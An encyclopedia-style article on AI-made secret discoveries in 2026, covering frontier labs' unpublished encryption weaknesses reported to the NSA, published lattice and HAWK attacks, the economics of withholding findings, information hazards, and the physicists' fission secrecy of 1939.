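# Secret discoveries made by AI and the private scientific advantage they give

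## What a secret discovery is and how it gives an advantage

A secret discovery is a finding that its holder deliberately keeps out of the public scientific record. Governments have long held such findings, above all in codebreaking and nuclear physics, and companies have kept recipes and manufacturing methods secret. AI became a possible new source of secret discoveries in 2026, when AI systems began to prove major theorems and find large numbers of flaws in widely used software. A handful of companies own the systems that do this best. These companies, called frontier labs, train the most capable AI models and include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A frontier lab that finds something can publish it, sell it, tell only its government, or stay silent. If it stays silent, it has a private scientific advantage, which is whatever it can do with the finding that others cannot do until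 they learn of it or find it themselves.

*Removing Knowledge*, by the historian of science Peter Galison (2004), describes a distinction that American classifiers have drawn since 1945 between "subjective" and "objective" secrets. A subjective secret, such as the hour of a parachute drop, is short, easy to grasp, open to change, and worthless soon after the event. An objective secret is technical, may take volumes to write out, and does not go out of date. It is also determinable, meaning that anyone who asks the right question, with enough effort and equipment, will get the same answer. Galison's example is the number of neutrons that a uranium nucleus emits when it splits. Secret discoveries are objective secrets, so even if their holders lock up the documents, rediscovery, in which another party finds the same thing independently, is always possible in principle.

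The word "deliberately" also matters in the definition, because it excludes ordinary delays before publication. By August 22, 2026, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had a computer-checked proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. They released it on September 7, though according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, they had wanted more time to produce a more elegant write-up. Staying silent for sixteen days to improve a write-up is ordinary scientific practice, but during that time it has much the same effect as secrecy, and the two can be hard to tell apart from outside.

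### Four kinds of discovery

Some discoveries are weaknesses in systems on which other people rely. An attacker may be able to use a flaw in OpenSSL, a software library that encrypts much of the traffic on the web, until the library's maintainers repair it and users install the repair. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, counted 39 OpenSSL vulnerabilities published from January to August 5, 2026, against 6 in all of 2025. It could confirm that AI had found 18 of the 39. These figures leave out flaws that finders kept secret, which nobody can count. The weaknesses in encryption that frontier labs found in 2026 and have not published are also of this kind. A secret weakness gives its finder an advantage over the people who depend on the system, and a repair ends that advantage even if the repairer never learns that someone else knew.

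A secret discovery can also be a method or product that its holder can sell, such as a drug, an alloy or a cheaper way of making a chemical. The law protects many of these as trade secrets, meaning commercially valuable information whose owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. On military secrets, a task force of the US Defense Science Board (1970), a panel of scientists advising the Pentagon, concluded that the technical information most worth classifying is close to design and production, in detailed drawings and special manufacturing techniques. The panel thought there was little to gain from classifying basic research.

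Basic research yields an understanding of nature or mathematics, such as a theorem, a measured constant, or the mechanism of a disease. Its holder usually has to build something on it before it gives any advantage. One unusual American nuclear rule follows this logic. Galison recounts that a technique for separating isotopes is not classified until it shows "reasonable potential" for producing practical quantities of bomb material. A finding can also belong to two kinds at once. A theorem about factoring large numbers is pure mathematics, but if it yields a fast enough algorithm, it also reveals a weakness in every system whose encryption assumes that factoring is hard.

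The last kind is an improvement to AI itself, which, unlike the other kinds, can make the search for further discoveries of any kind faster or cheaper. METR quotes Google DeepMind's 2025 announcement that AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better algorithms, had sped up one important computation in the company's Gemini models by 23 percent and so cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. OpenAI has reported that work by its model GPT‑5.6 Sol made the model's text generation more than 15 percent more efficient. The companies chose to announce these gains, but METR thinks it "quite plausible" that labs are making other algorithmic discoveries at an increasing rate and not disclosing them. The evidence for this is indirect. METR found no clear acceleration in seven public records of algorithmic progress, among them contests to train small models quickly, which is puzzling given how well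 AI seems to do on such problems. Confidentiality would explain this, but so would several more ordinary possibilities that METR lists, such as differences in spending or in how hard the problems are for language models.

### Cheap to copy, dear to find

Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, a review of Romer's Nobel-winning work on growth, explains that ideas, unlike other property, are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use one at once without using it up. Output is *F*(*A*, *X*), where *A* is the stock of ideas and *X* is everything else used in production, such as workers, machines and materials. Doubling *X* alone doubles output, because a second factory can follow the same instructions as the first.

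The same secret discovery is worth more to those with more resources to apply it to. Suppose it raises a firm's stock of ideas from *A* to *A*′. The firm's gain is *F*(*A*′, *X*) − *F*(*A*, *X*), and a firm ten times larger gains ten times as much. A 1 percent cut in training time is worth very little to a university group but a great deal to a company that spends billions on training. Discoveries of weaknesses are an exception, because a small group of hackers can do damage far out of proportion to its resources.

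Nonrivalry also makes secrets hard to trade. Kenneth Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, pointed out that buyers cannot judge what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have acquired it for nothing. Any buyer can also reproduce it "at little or no cost" and so destroy the seller's monopoly. Without special legal protection, the discoverer can keep an effective monopoly only by using the information rather than selling it. Arrow doubted that this would always be worth much, because others may be better at exploiting the information.

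Making a discovery, by contrast, can take a lot of effort, and the clearest recent measure of how much is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids with friction move. Since 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for an answer to whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds growing without bound in a finite time. According to the company's own account, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on September 8, 2026, its researchers heard rumours on September 1 that two of the Clay Institute's problems had been solved. They had a new internal model, still in training, and they set groups of AI agents running on it to work on all the open prize problems at once, with separate groups trying to prove and to disprove the Navier–Stokes conjecture. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to settle a version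 of the easier question about the Euler equations. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler result, and passed the most useful ideas from group to group.

The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once. On September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started, it reached a proof that the flow can break down. The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion output tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), which is very roughly the length of a million books, and the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages. The total across all the problems was about 300 billion tokens, so more than half of the output went to problems other than Navier–Stokes, and a discoverer has to pay for the failures among them too.

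Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, Quanta Magazine reported. An outside estimate gives a similar order of magnitude. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT‑6 Astra, the weaker model that OpenAI was then selling. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes share comes to $6.5 million. These figures exclude the cost of training the model and the years that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain, had spent developing the strategy the proof relied on.

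Checking the proof took far less effort than finding it. GPT‑6 Astra needed 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every logical step, and to complete the verification. People still had to confirm that the Lean statement matched the Clay Institute's problem, and verification doesn't show that anyone understands the proof. But a lab that can check its own result by machine can be confident in it without showing it to outside experts, which removes one of the older reasons for sharing results. This applies to mathematics and to many software flaws, which a lab can test by trying the attack, but not to drugs, which have to go through trials in patients.

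### Lead time, use and effect

A secret's value depends first on lead time, the time between the discovery and the moment a rival has the same knowledge. Nobody knows the lead time in advance, so it helps to consider the secret's half-life, the time after which there is an even chance that someone else has found it. The phrase is sometimes used in intelligence policy. Peter Swire, writing for Just Security in 2015, cited the "declining half-life of secrets" as a reason to bring more outside views into decisions about surveillance. The Defense Science Board's task force had earlier guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for perhaps five years on average, and advised against relying on more than one year for anything vital.

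A secret discovery gives its holder no advantage until it is put to use. Suppose that it is worth *v* a year to a sole user, that its half-life as a secret is *h* years, and that the chance of someone else finding it stays constant over time. If the holder needs *d* years to put it to use, its expected value is about 1.44 × *v* × *h* × 2^(−*d*/*h*). A delay of one half-life loses half the value, and a delay of two loses three quarters. A software flaw that an attacker may be able to use the same night can therefore be worth keeping even if its half-life is a few months. A new material that takes ten years to bring to market may not be, unless the owner has a patent or the process is very hard to guess. The constant chance is a simplification. The rumours of September 1, for example, must have raised the odds of a rival result on fluid equations considerably in one afternoon.

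The remaining factor is what using the discovery achieves. The Navier–Stokes proof has no immediate practical consequences, as Quanta Magazine noted, because real fluids consist of molecules and the equations treat them as perfectly continuous. Keeping the proof secret would have given OpenAI almost no advantage. It was valuable to the company because it could show the world what the new model could do, so OpenAI had to publish it, and did so three days after the agents found it. Many of the most impressive discoveries are probably like this. The discoveries most worth keeping secret may look much duller from outside, such as a faster way to train a model or an error in a few lines of code.

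### What AI changes

The Defense Science Board's task force warned that a technical lead "will be transitory unless each advance is followed by another". For most of history that condition was hard to meet, since one laboratory rarely makes several important discoveries in quick succession. A frontier AI lab might be able to meet it. OpenAI's agents settled a major question about the Euler equations and then the Navier–Stokes problem within one week, and the company could assign them another problem the next. Ross King, who built the first robot to make scientific discoveries by running its own experiments, expects thousands of AI scientists to work together on single problems and warns that such systems could "concentrate scientific power" (*The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, 2026). The pace is uneven so far, with METR's public data showing a sharp acceleration in finding software vulnerabilities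 and a likely one in mathematics.

Searches on this scale also need computing power that few possess. A large company or a government can easily spend a few million dollars, but most mathematics departments cannot. The companies with the computing power are also the ones that sell scientists their tools. Buckmaster had used OpenAI's products in his research, and he publicly questioned whether private material from that work could have played a role in the company's result. OpenAI replied that it had accessed no specific user data, but it could not rule out that de-identified data from his and Alpöge's use had helped to improve its models. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raised the broader worry that a provider of research tools can compete with its own customers using vastly more resources than they have.

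However, money alone would not have been enough, because the model that found the proof was not for sale. This seems the most important of the changes. If a lab withholds the model as well as the discovery, outsiders can neither repeat the search nor estimate what else it would find. Labs have withheld models before. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), published by AI Frontiers, described how OpenAI launched GPT‑5 but for months held back another model that was much better at mathematics. A lab can also sell a model but restrict its uses, as Anthropic did when it limited the help that Claude Fable 5 gives with building frontier AI models. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected labs to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected public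 release. Participants also named pressures against secrecy, including the need for revenue, leaks by insiders, and a culture of boasting about capabilities. All three were present in some form in September 2026.

### Four views, and where they part

People hold roughly four views on what the holders of secret discoveries should do. Some would withhold dangerous findings because they are information hazards, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for risks that arise from the spread of true information. Others would publish by default, because science is a commons that everyone draws on and adds to. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (Williams, 2026) argues that AI lets companies fence off this commons as English landowners once fenced off common land. Defenders of commercial secrecy can cite Arrow, who wanted information to be free once it existed but conceded that this "provides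 no incentive for investment in research". Still others worry less about any single finding than about a growing stock of them, which might give one company or state a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.

Much of the disagreement is about four questions. If others usually rediscover a finding within months, withholding a dangerous one protects people only briefly, and a lead based on secrets is also brief. If Arrow was right that productive use must reveal information "at least in part", a holder may have to choose between keeping a secret and profiting from it. If people cannot understand what a machine has found, publishing it may give the public less than advocates of publication hope. The hardest question may be whether outsiders can hold the owner of a secret to account without seeing it. According to the *International AI Safety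 Report 2026* (2026), developers already have critical information about their systems that policymakers lack.

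## Weaknesses in encryption that AI found in 2026 and that remain unpublished

The best-documented secret discoveries by AI so far are weaknesses in encryption. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI found flaws in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government and have not published what they found. Anthropic published other results about encryption in the same months, and people have often confused those with the unpublished flaws.

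### What encryption rests on

When a browser first connects to a bank, the two machines share no secret, and an eavesdropper may see everything they send. Public-key encryption still lets them agree on a secret key. Each user has a private key and a public key, which software calculates from the private one. This calculation is easy to do but, as far as anyone knows, far too slow to reverse. The web relies on two main systems, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. RSA uses the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is slow. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different problem and needs much shorter keys. Both also provide digital signatures, which let a browser check that a website is genuine, or a phone check that an update came from its manufacturer.

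Nobody has proved that either problem is hard. Cryptographers assume both are because decades of attempts to find a fast method for ordinary computers have failed. In September, Pimpale (2026) warned in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that AI might overturn these assumptions. A fast method for both problems exists for quantum computers, but nobody has built one large enough to run it. Governments are already preparing for that possibility. President Trump's executive order of June 2026, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, cites the risk that adversaries will collect American data now and decrypt it once such computers work.

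A weakness in encryption can remain useful to those who know about it even after the encryption is replaced, whereas repairing an ordinary software flaw normally ends their advantage. A bank that replaces its encryption protects only its future messages, and anyone who recorded the old ones can still try to read them.

Post-quantum schemes rely on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, even with a quantum computer. The leading schemes use lattices, which are regular grids of points, in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point closest to a given position is easy in two dimensions but seems to become extremely slow in several hundred. Lattice problems have little in common with factoring or elliptic curves, so a shortcut against today's systems would not necessarily work against lattices. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American civilian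 encryption standards, has been releasing post-quantum standards since 2024. Two of them, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, use lattices with extra algebraic structure that makes the schemes more efficient.

### What Anthropic published

Anthropic's post *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 28, 2026) describes two attacks that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview developed. One was against HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that is a candidate in a NIST competition for further post-quantum standards. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Mythos Preview found a better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who did not specialize in lattices.

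For HAWK-256, the smallest version of the scheme, the estimated work of recovering a private key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a reduction by a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reported that it fell from 2^150 to 2^108 and from 2^288 to 2^182 for the two larger versions. Even 2^108 steps are far beyond any computer. No product used HAWK, so none needed repair. The designers could restore the original security by doubling the key size, but the scheme would lose many of the features that made it attractive.

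The other attack was on a weakened version of AES, the cipher that encrypts most web traffic once the two sides have agreed on a key. AES-128 scrambles its input in ten rounds, and cryptographers routinely study versions with fewer rounds to judge the full cipher's safety margin. Mythos Preview made the best attack of its type on seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster, depending on how one measures. The attack is still impractical because the victim would have to encrypt about 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker, and it does not work on the full ten rounds.

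The AES work also involved little human input. The model's first runs ended with messages saying there was nothing easy to find in the world's most-studied block cipher. A researcher told it to look for new ideas instead, sent three more substantive prompts over the next few days, and left it to produce about a billion tokens of output. The model found its result in a week, but two Anthropic researchers, neither a cryptographer, needed nearly a month to become confident in it. The HAWK attack was much easier to check, because anyone can run it from start to finish and see whether it recovers the key.

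Checking its own results by machine gives a lab an advantage that was very large for the Navier–Stokes proof but does not extend to every mathematical secret. If an attack takes too much computation to run, the lab may need outside experts to tell it whether the attack works. Unless the lab can produce a formal proof, it has a practical reason to share the finding with at least a few people.

Anthropic used coordinated disclosure for both results. It told HAWK's designers in June, gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners, and announced the attack on NIST's public mailing list on the day it published the papers. It also mentioned that it was still checking attacks on shortened versions of two other ciphers, LEA and Serpent. Anthropic ended the post by asking how researchers should react if a model finds a weakness in a system where an attack would do immediate harm. It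 thought academia, government and industry would all have to help answer this question, which soon became a practical one.

On November 30 the company published more papers, this time on lattices in general. It had shown them two weeks earlier to several outside cryptographers, who formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) and published their own assessment, also on November 30. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the most prominent result was a quantum attack on certain structured lattices. The number of steps in the attack grows roughly like *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*, where *n* measures the size of each structured component. Cryptographers had expected something closer to 2 raised to a multiple of *n*, which grows much faster. Making the components larger would therefore increase security much more slowly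 than designers had believed.

NIST's standards instead keep *n* at 256 and gain security by adding more components. At that size, the new attack needs vastly more computation than the known attacks, which are themselves far from feasible. CIRG estimated that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few for the new attack to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Anthropic also reported that it had found no better attack that runs on ordinary computers against any mainstream lattice system, and no better attack of any kind on lattices without the extra structure.

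The reviewers advised everyone to keep switching to post-quantum encryption, since a quantum computer could break today's systems with far fewer resources. They expected someone to improve the attack soon, but could not tell whether improvements would eventually threaten the standards. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that Anthropic itself said the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices", which the new encryption relies on.

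### The private reports and the pauses

While Anthropic was publishing these results, it and other labs were also talking to the government in private. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), an Axios report of December 6, these conversations began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American codebreaking agency, that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another government body. They had not broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

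Anthropic and OpenAI have withheld the exact dates of their discoveries. In the July post, Anthropic's researchers called the HAWK and AES attacks the strongest they had found so far. If that was accurate, whatever Anthropic is now withholding probably came after late July.

The New York Times reported on December 3 that the NSA had responded some weeks earlier by asking OpenAI and Anthropic to halt their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises that account. VandeHei reported that one fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the work and use it to make its own progress.

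Two unnamed people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Google, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, had paused cryptography work at the NSA's request. The Reuters story of December 6, published by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), said that Google's cryptography research had come to a virtual standstill in November. One of the two sources said that Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October. Neither gave a date for OpenAI, but The Information, a technology news site, had reported on November 30 that OpenAI had recently paused such work. VandeHei, however, wrote that it was unclear whether all the labs had complied.

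Anthropic's reported pause seems slightly inconsistent with its lattice papers, which it sent to reviewers on November 16, and nobody has publicly explained this. The company may have finished that research before October, or the pause may not have covered it. The private reports and the published papers may also have involved different people.

### Two warnings on one day

The government made part of the story public on December 2, in two texts that seem at first to conflict about how serious the threat is. One is a joint statement by the NSA, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. They wrote that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". After consulting the companies, they judged that recent advances in AI "do not present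 an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography".

The NSA issued the other text on its own, for the owners and operators of national security systems, which hold classified and military information. It urged them to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption immediately. Slashdot's *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) quotes the agency as writing that the discoveries, "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing", amounted to "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two texts.

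The two statements are probably compatible. The three agencies denied only that the threat was both immediate and widespread, so it could still be widespread but some years away, or immediate but narrow. The NSA used "significant threat" to describe the discoveries and quantum computers together, a qualification that The Rupture Brief's summary left out. The statements also had different readers. People who guard military secrets have to worry about a message that an adversary records today and reads in fifteen years, while most shoppers do not mind much if somebody eventually decrypts an old order. Still, the officials who drafted them wrote for effect as well as accuracy, and had reasons to avoid causing panic or giving hints.

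Matishak and Martin reported that the NSA's technical guidance told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, some of them widely used to secure websites, sign software and run cryptocurrencies. None of these methods was approved for national security systems in the first place, and the agency did not claim that anyone had broken or weakened them. It suggested that systems that could not yet switch could use larger versions of established methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap.

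Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, wrote that the agency had not named the companies or the algorithms, or made clear whether the private disclosures went beyond what was already public. The Financial Times reported the next day that private breakthroughs at OpenAI and Anthropic had prompted the NSA's warning, not the lattice papers.

NIST issued a short statement late on December 3. It said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards, told organisations to speed up the switch to them aggressively, and promised an earlier date for retiring the older standards. Soghoian (2026) pointed out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that this confidence seemed to concern only the published lattice work. NIST named no affected algorithm and did not appear to address the private findings.

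### The joint statement of December 5

The two companies confirmed the outline three days later in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). Their researchers had "separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, were unrelated to the lattice papers, and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had reported them promptly to the government and had consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

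OpenAI and Anthropic also said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and decided not to publish their methods. They said they were adding safeguards to both internal and commercial models to stop the models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

The companies did not mention a pause in their joint statement. They defended their testing as normal practice in a field where people come to trust systems that survive attempts to break them, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries. They did not say that the research was continuing, though their defence could easily be read that way. When Reuters asked, OpenAI pointed to the joint statement and declined to comment further, while Anthropic, Google and the NSA did not respond. The reports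 of pauses therefore rely on unnamed sources cited by several news organisations, and no company has publicly confirmed or denied them. At least some of the work probably stopped, given the number of independent reports.

The companies' plans for their own systems may be more informative than their wording. The labs that hold the secret are moving to post-quantum encryption years before most other organisations had planned to. They are due to finish by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now, and their critical systems will finish earlier. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), a fact sheet on the June order, gave agencies until 2030 or 2031, depending on the use, to move their most valuable systems. In March, Google had recommended 2029.

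This is a mild private scientific advantage, since the holders knew before anyone else how urgently to move. The evidence is not conclusive, because AI companies can replace their software faster than a government can, and they would have looked foolish urging everyone else to hurry while keeping to their own old schedule. They also gave away part of the advantage by warning the public.

### The rules the NSA is considering

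The pauses may lead to more lasting restrictions. Reuters' two sources said the NSA had drafted possible rules and shared them with AI companies. Under these rules, people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work would need a US government security clearance, and the NSA would get a first look at any significant finding in AI-assisted codebreaking. The companies would also have to limit their commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms, which the joint statement suggests OpenAI and Anthropic have already begun to do.

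Reuters could not determine whether the NSA intends these as formal requirements, which agency would enforce them, or how widely they would apply. Private employees often need clearances to work on government contracts, but the government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. Geo News noted that doing so here would be the strictest American limit on cryptography since the government's failed attempt to control encryption software in the 1990s.

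Such rules would be hardest on foreign researchers. American AI companies employ experts from all over the world and would have to seek exemptions for them or reserve the most important research for American staff. One of the sources said the government might classify some foreign cryptographers' own work in a way that barred them from reading it. These researchers would still remember the result, at least for a while, but they would lose access to the notes, the model's output, and any later work that built on it, and presumably the right to discuss it with anyone.

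According to Reuters' sources, researchers at the companies are frustrated. One source said work has nearly stopped just when everyone is worried about weaknesses in old algorithms. The pause had already delayed Anthropic by almost two months, the source said, and by some estimates China's models are only about 90 days behind American ones. Christopher Soghoian, a privacy and security expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies could do the same research. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast broadcast on December 6 that encryption was a special case and that the government was right to decide "who sees what when".

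The NSA may already have more influence than any published rule gives it. VandeHei reported that it examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes delays them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. He compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime" and could not find out why officials keep it quiet. If his account is right, the government is withholding both the discoveries and some of its decisions about the models that make them.

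### What outsiders do not know

Neither the companies nor the government has named an affected scheme. The joint statement rules out NIST's post-quantum standards, and the agencies' reference to cryptography "currently in use" rules out candidates such as HAWK. RSA, elliptic curves and many other schemes remain possible. Soghoian collected guesses from several well-informed people, some of whom may have had inside information. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said that Cloudflare had received a briefing and that the matter was serious, and advised people to assume that the problem affects both RSA and elliptic curves. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, studied which algorithms the NSA's guidance flagged and inferred that somebody may have found an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. The security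 writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that one such curve, P-256, was broken.

These guesses roughly agree, but they are not independent, since all of these people had read the same guidance and could have heard the same rumours. Valsorda's inference is also weaker than it looks, because even before this year the NSA did not approve 256-bit curves for its most sensitive systems. It therefore had a reason to flag them whatever the labs had found.

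It is also unclear how serious the weaknesses are. Schneier warned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. They usually call a scheme broken once an attack exists that beats its claimed security, even if the attack is impractical to run. The best published attack on P-256 needs about 2^128 steps. An attack with 2^100 steps would take hundreds of millions of times less work and would be a major result for cryptographers, but it would still be out of reach in practice. An attack with 2^70 steps would be an emergency. "No immediate threat" is compatible with a 2^100-step attack and hard to reconcile with a 2^70-step attack, but there are many possibilities between them.

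The discoveries might not be complete attacks. VandeHei's account, in which the labs thought they could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power, suggests either a known attack that still needs too much computation or a promising but unfinished line of research. These would call for different responses, because a lab can estimate the computation a known attack needs and plan around it, whereas a half-finished idea could lead nowhere or could get dramatically better in a week, as ideas in the fluid-equation work did. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, read the joint statement as a strong sign that no collapse was imminent, but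 operators cannot tell from either conclusion how many years are left.

This uncertainty has already cost investors money. Bitcoin depends on elliptic-curve signatures, and its price fell by more than a quarter between December 1 and December 5, from nearly $59,600 to about $43,200. The Rupture Brief reported that the price jumped by about $1,400 within three minutes of the joint statement's release and lost the gain by mid-afternoon. Traders were evidently trying to work out from a short, carefully worded statement whether those signatures were still secure. Anyone who already knew could have made a great deal of money, although there are no reports that anyone did.

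Outsiders know only some of the people who have seen the findings. Researchers at each of the two companies know their own findings, and the NSA has received reports from both. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NSA briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told the Financial Times that the discovery was new and valid. His statement is confirmation from outside the United States, but it does not show how much detail the British received, or whether Cloudflare learned anything beyond the need to hurry. Whitehouse spoke of one discovery, while the companies spoke of "weaknesses" and have not said whether they found the same thing. Soghoian understands that those who know the details have promised secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they speak.

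Soghoian pointed out that only people with access to classified information could say whether the NSA already knew about the weakness. The agency has employed large numbers of mathematicians for decades, so it may have. Whitehouse's use of the word "new" suggests that it did not, though allies do not tell each other everything. If the NSA did know, the labs rediscovered a weakness that the agency had been free to exploit while the public kept relying on the encryption.

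## The case for withholding dangerous discoveries

Anthropic and OpenAI have told the public that some encryption is weak but not how to attack it. The main argument for withholding the method is that nobody can undo a publication. A lab that expects to learn more about a finding's danger can hold it back now and still publish it next year if the danger turns out to be small.

Publishing a security flaw also alerts attackers and defenders on the same day, and attackers may be able to act sooner because they need only one unrepaired system, while defenders have to repair them all. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) covered an August open letter from more than 100 companies, which warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. The letter, which OpenAI posted as *Collective cyberdefense*, calls for flaws to be reported privately to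 the people who can fix them.

Delaying publication can help even if the secret is sure to get out. Suppose that defenders need a year to replace a weak scheme, working at a steady pace, and that the secret's half-life is six months. If the holder publishes the method at once, attackers learn it while every system is still exposed. If the holder withholds it, an average of 46 percent of systems will still be exposed when an attacker finds it. With a half-life of a year, the figure is 28 percent. With a half-life of three months, it is 66 percent, so withholding could protect about a third of systems even when the secret leaks quickly. This assumes that defenders start work immediately, which they will do only if somebody warns them, and a warning may also help attackers.

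### Four ways in which information can be hazardous

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) classifies the harms that true information can do, partly by the kind of information that spreads. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus or the blueprint of a hydrogen bomb. The unpublished attacks on encryption are data hazards.

An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous to spread even without details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using fission to make a bomb, which might be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Just showing that something is possible can encourage others to try it. The American warnings of December 2026 carried this risk, since every codebreaking agency in the world learned from them that there was something to find.

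An attention hazard arises when drawing attention to information that is already public causes harm. An adversary has countless possible lines of attack and gains from learning which ones worry the experts. Bostrom adds that clumsy suppression can have the same effect, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the idea is valuable. A signalling hazard arises when an action reveals something about the person or organisation that takes it. Bostrom's examples mostly concern reputation, such as scholars who avoid a subject because it attracts cranks, but the concept also fits the clue the labs gave by hurrying to replace their own encryption.

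Leaving out the method therefore removes only the data hazard. Getting defenders to act requires accepting some of the other hazards. How much those matter depends on how much a hint shortens the search.

Bostrom also considers whether a leader should slow down its own research. If no country can keep its weapons secret once they are more than about one generation ahead of its enemy's, a leader who races further ahead would only speed up both sides. This reasoning might support the NSA's requests that labs pause their cryptography work, because nobody can steal an attack that nobody has found. But Bostrom was describing a country so superior that it faced little serious threat, and a lead of perhaps 90 days over Chinese models doesn't provide that kind of security.

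Bostrom's paper does not argue for secrecy, though people who favour withholding often cite it. It lists the possible harms of information without weighing them against the benefits. Bostrom thinks the best response is often to do nothing, and he warns that restrictions on information have often served special interests.

### The physicists' silence, 1939–1941

The most famous attempt by scientists to censor themselves concerned nuclear fission. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, reconstructed it from letters and interviews. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried since 1933 that a neutron might make a nucleus release two more, starting an enormously powerful chain reaction. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps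 one or two other countries. Leading British physicists found secrecy alien to science. They also thought his reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the forms he then had in mind.

In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, learned that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them. He urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely possibility and Szilard by assuming the worst and taking precautions.

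On February 2 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was also working on fission. He suggested that physicists might have to stop publishing, and said he would send a cable if they agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot too, but did not mention secrecy. After weeks without a cable, the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they reported in print that fission releases neutrons.

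The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on March 16, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then pressed for secrecy, and Fermi, who hated the idea, went along with the majority and asked the journal to delay publication. When the French paper appeared, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would determine whether a chain reaction could work.

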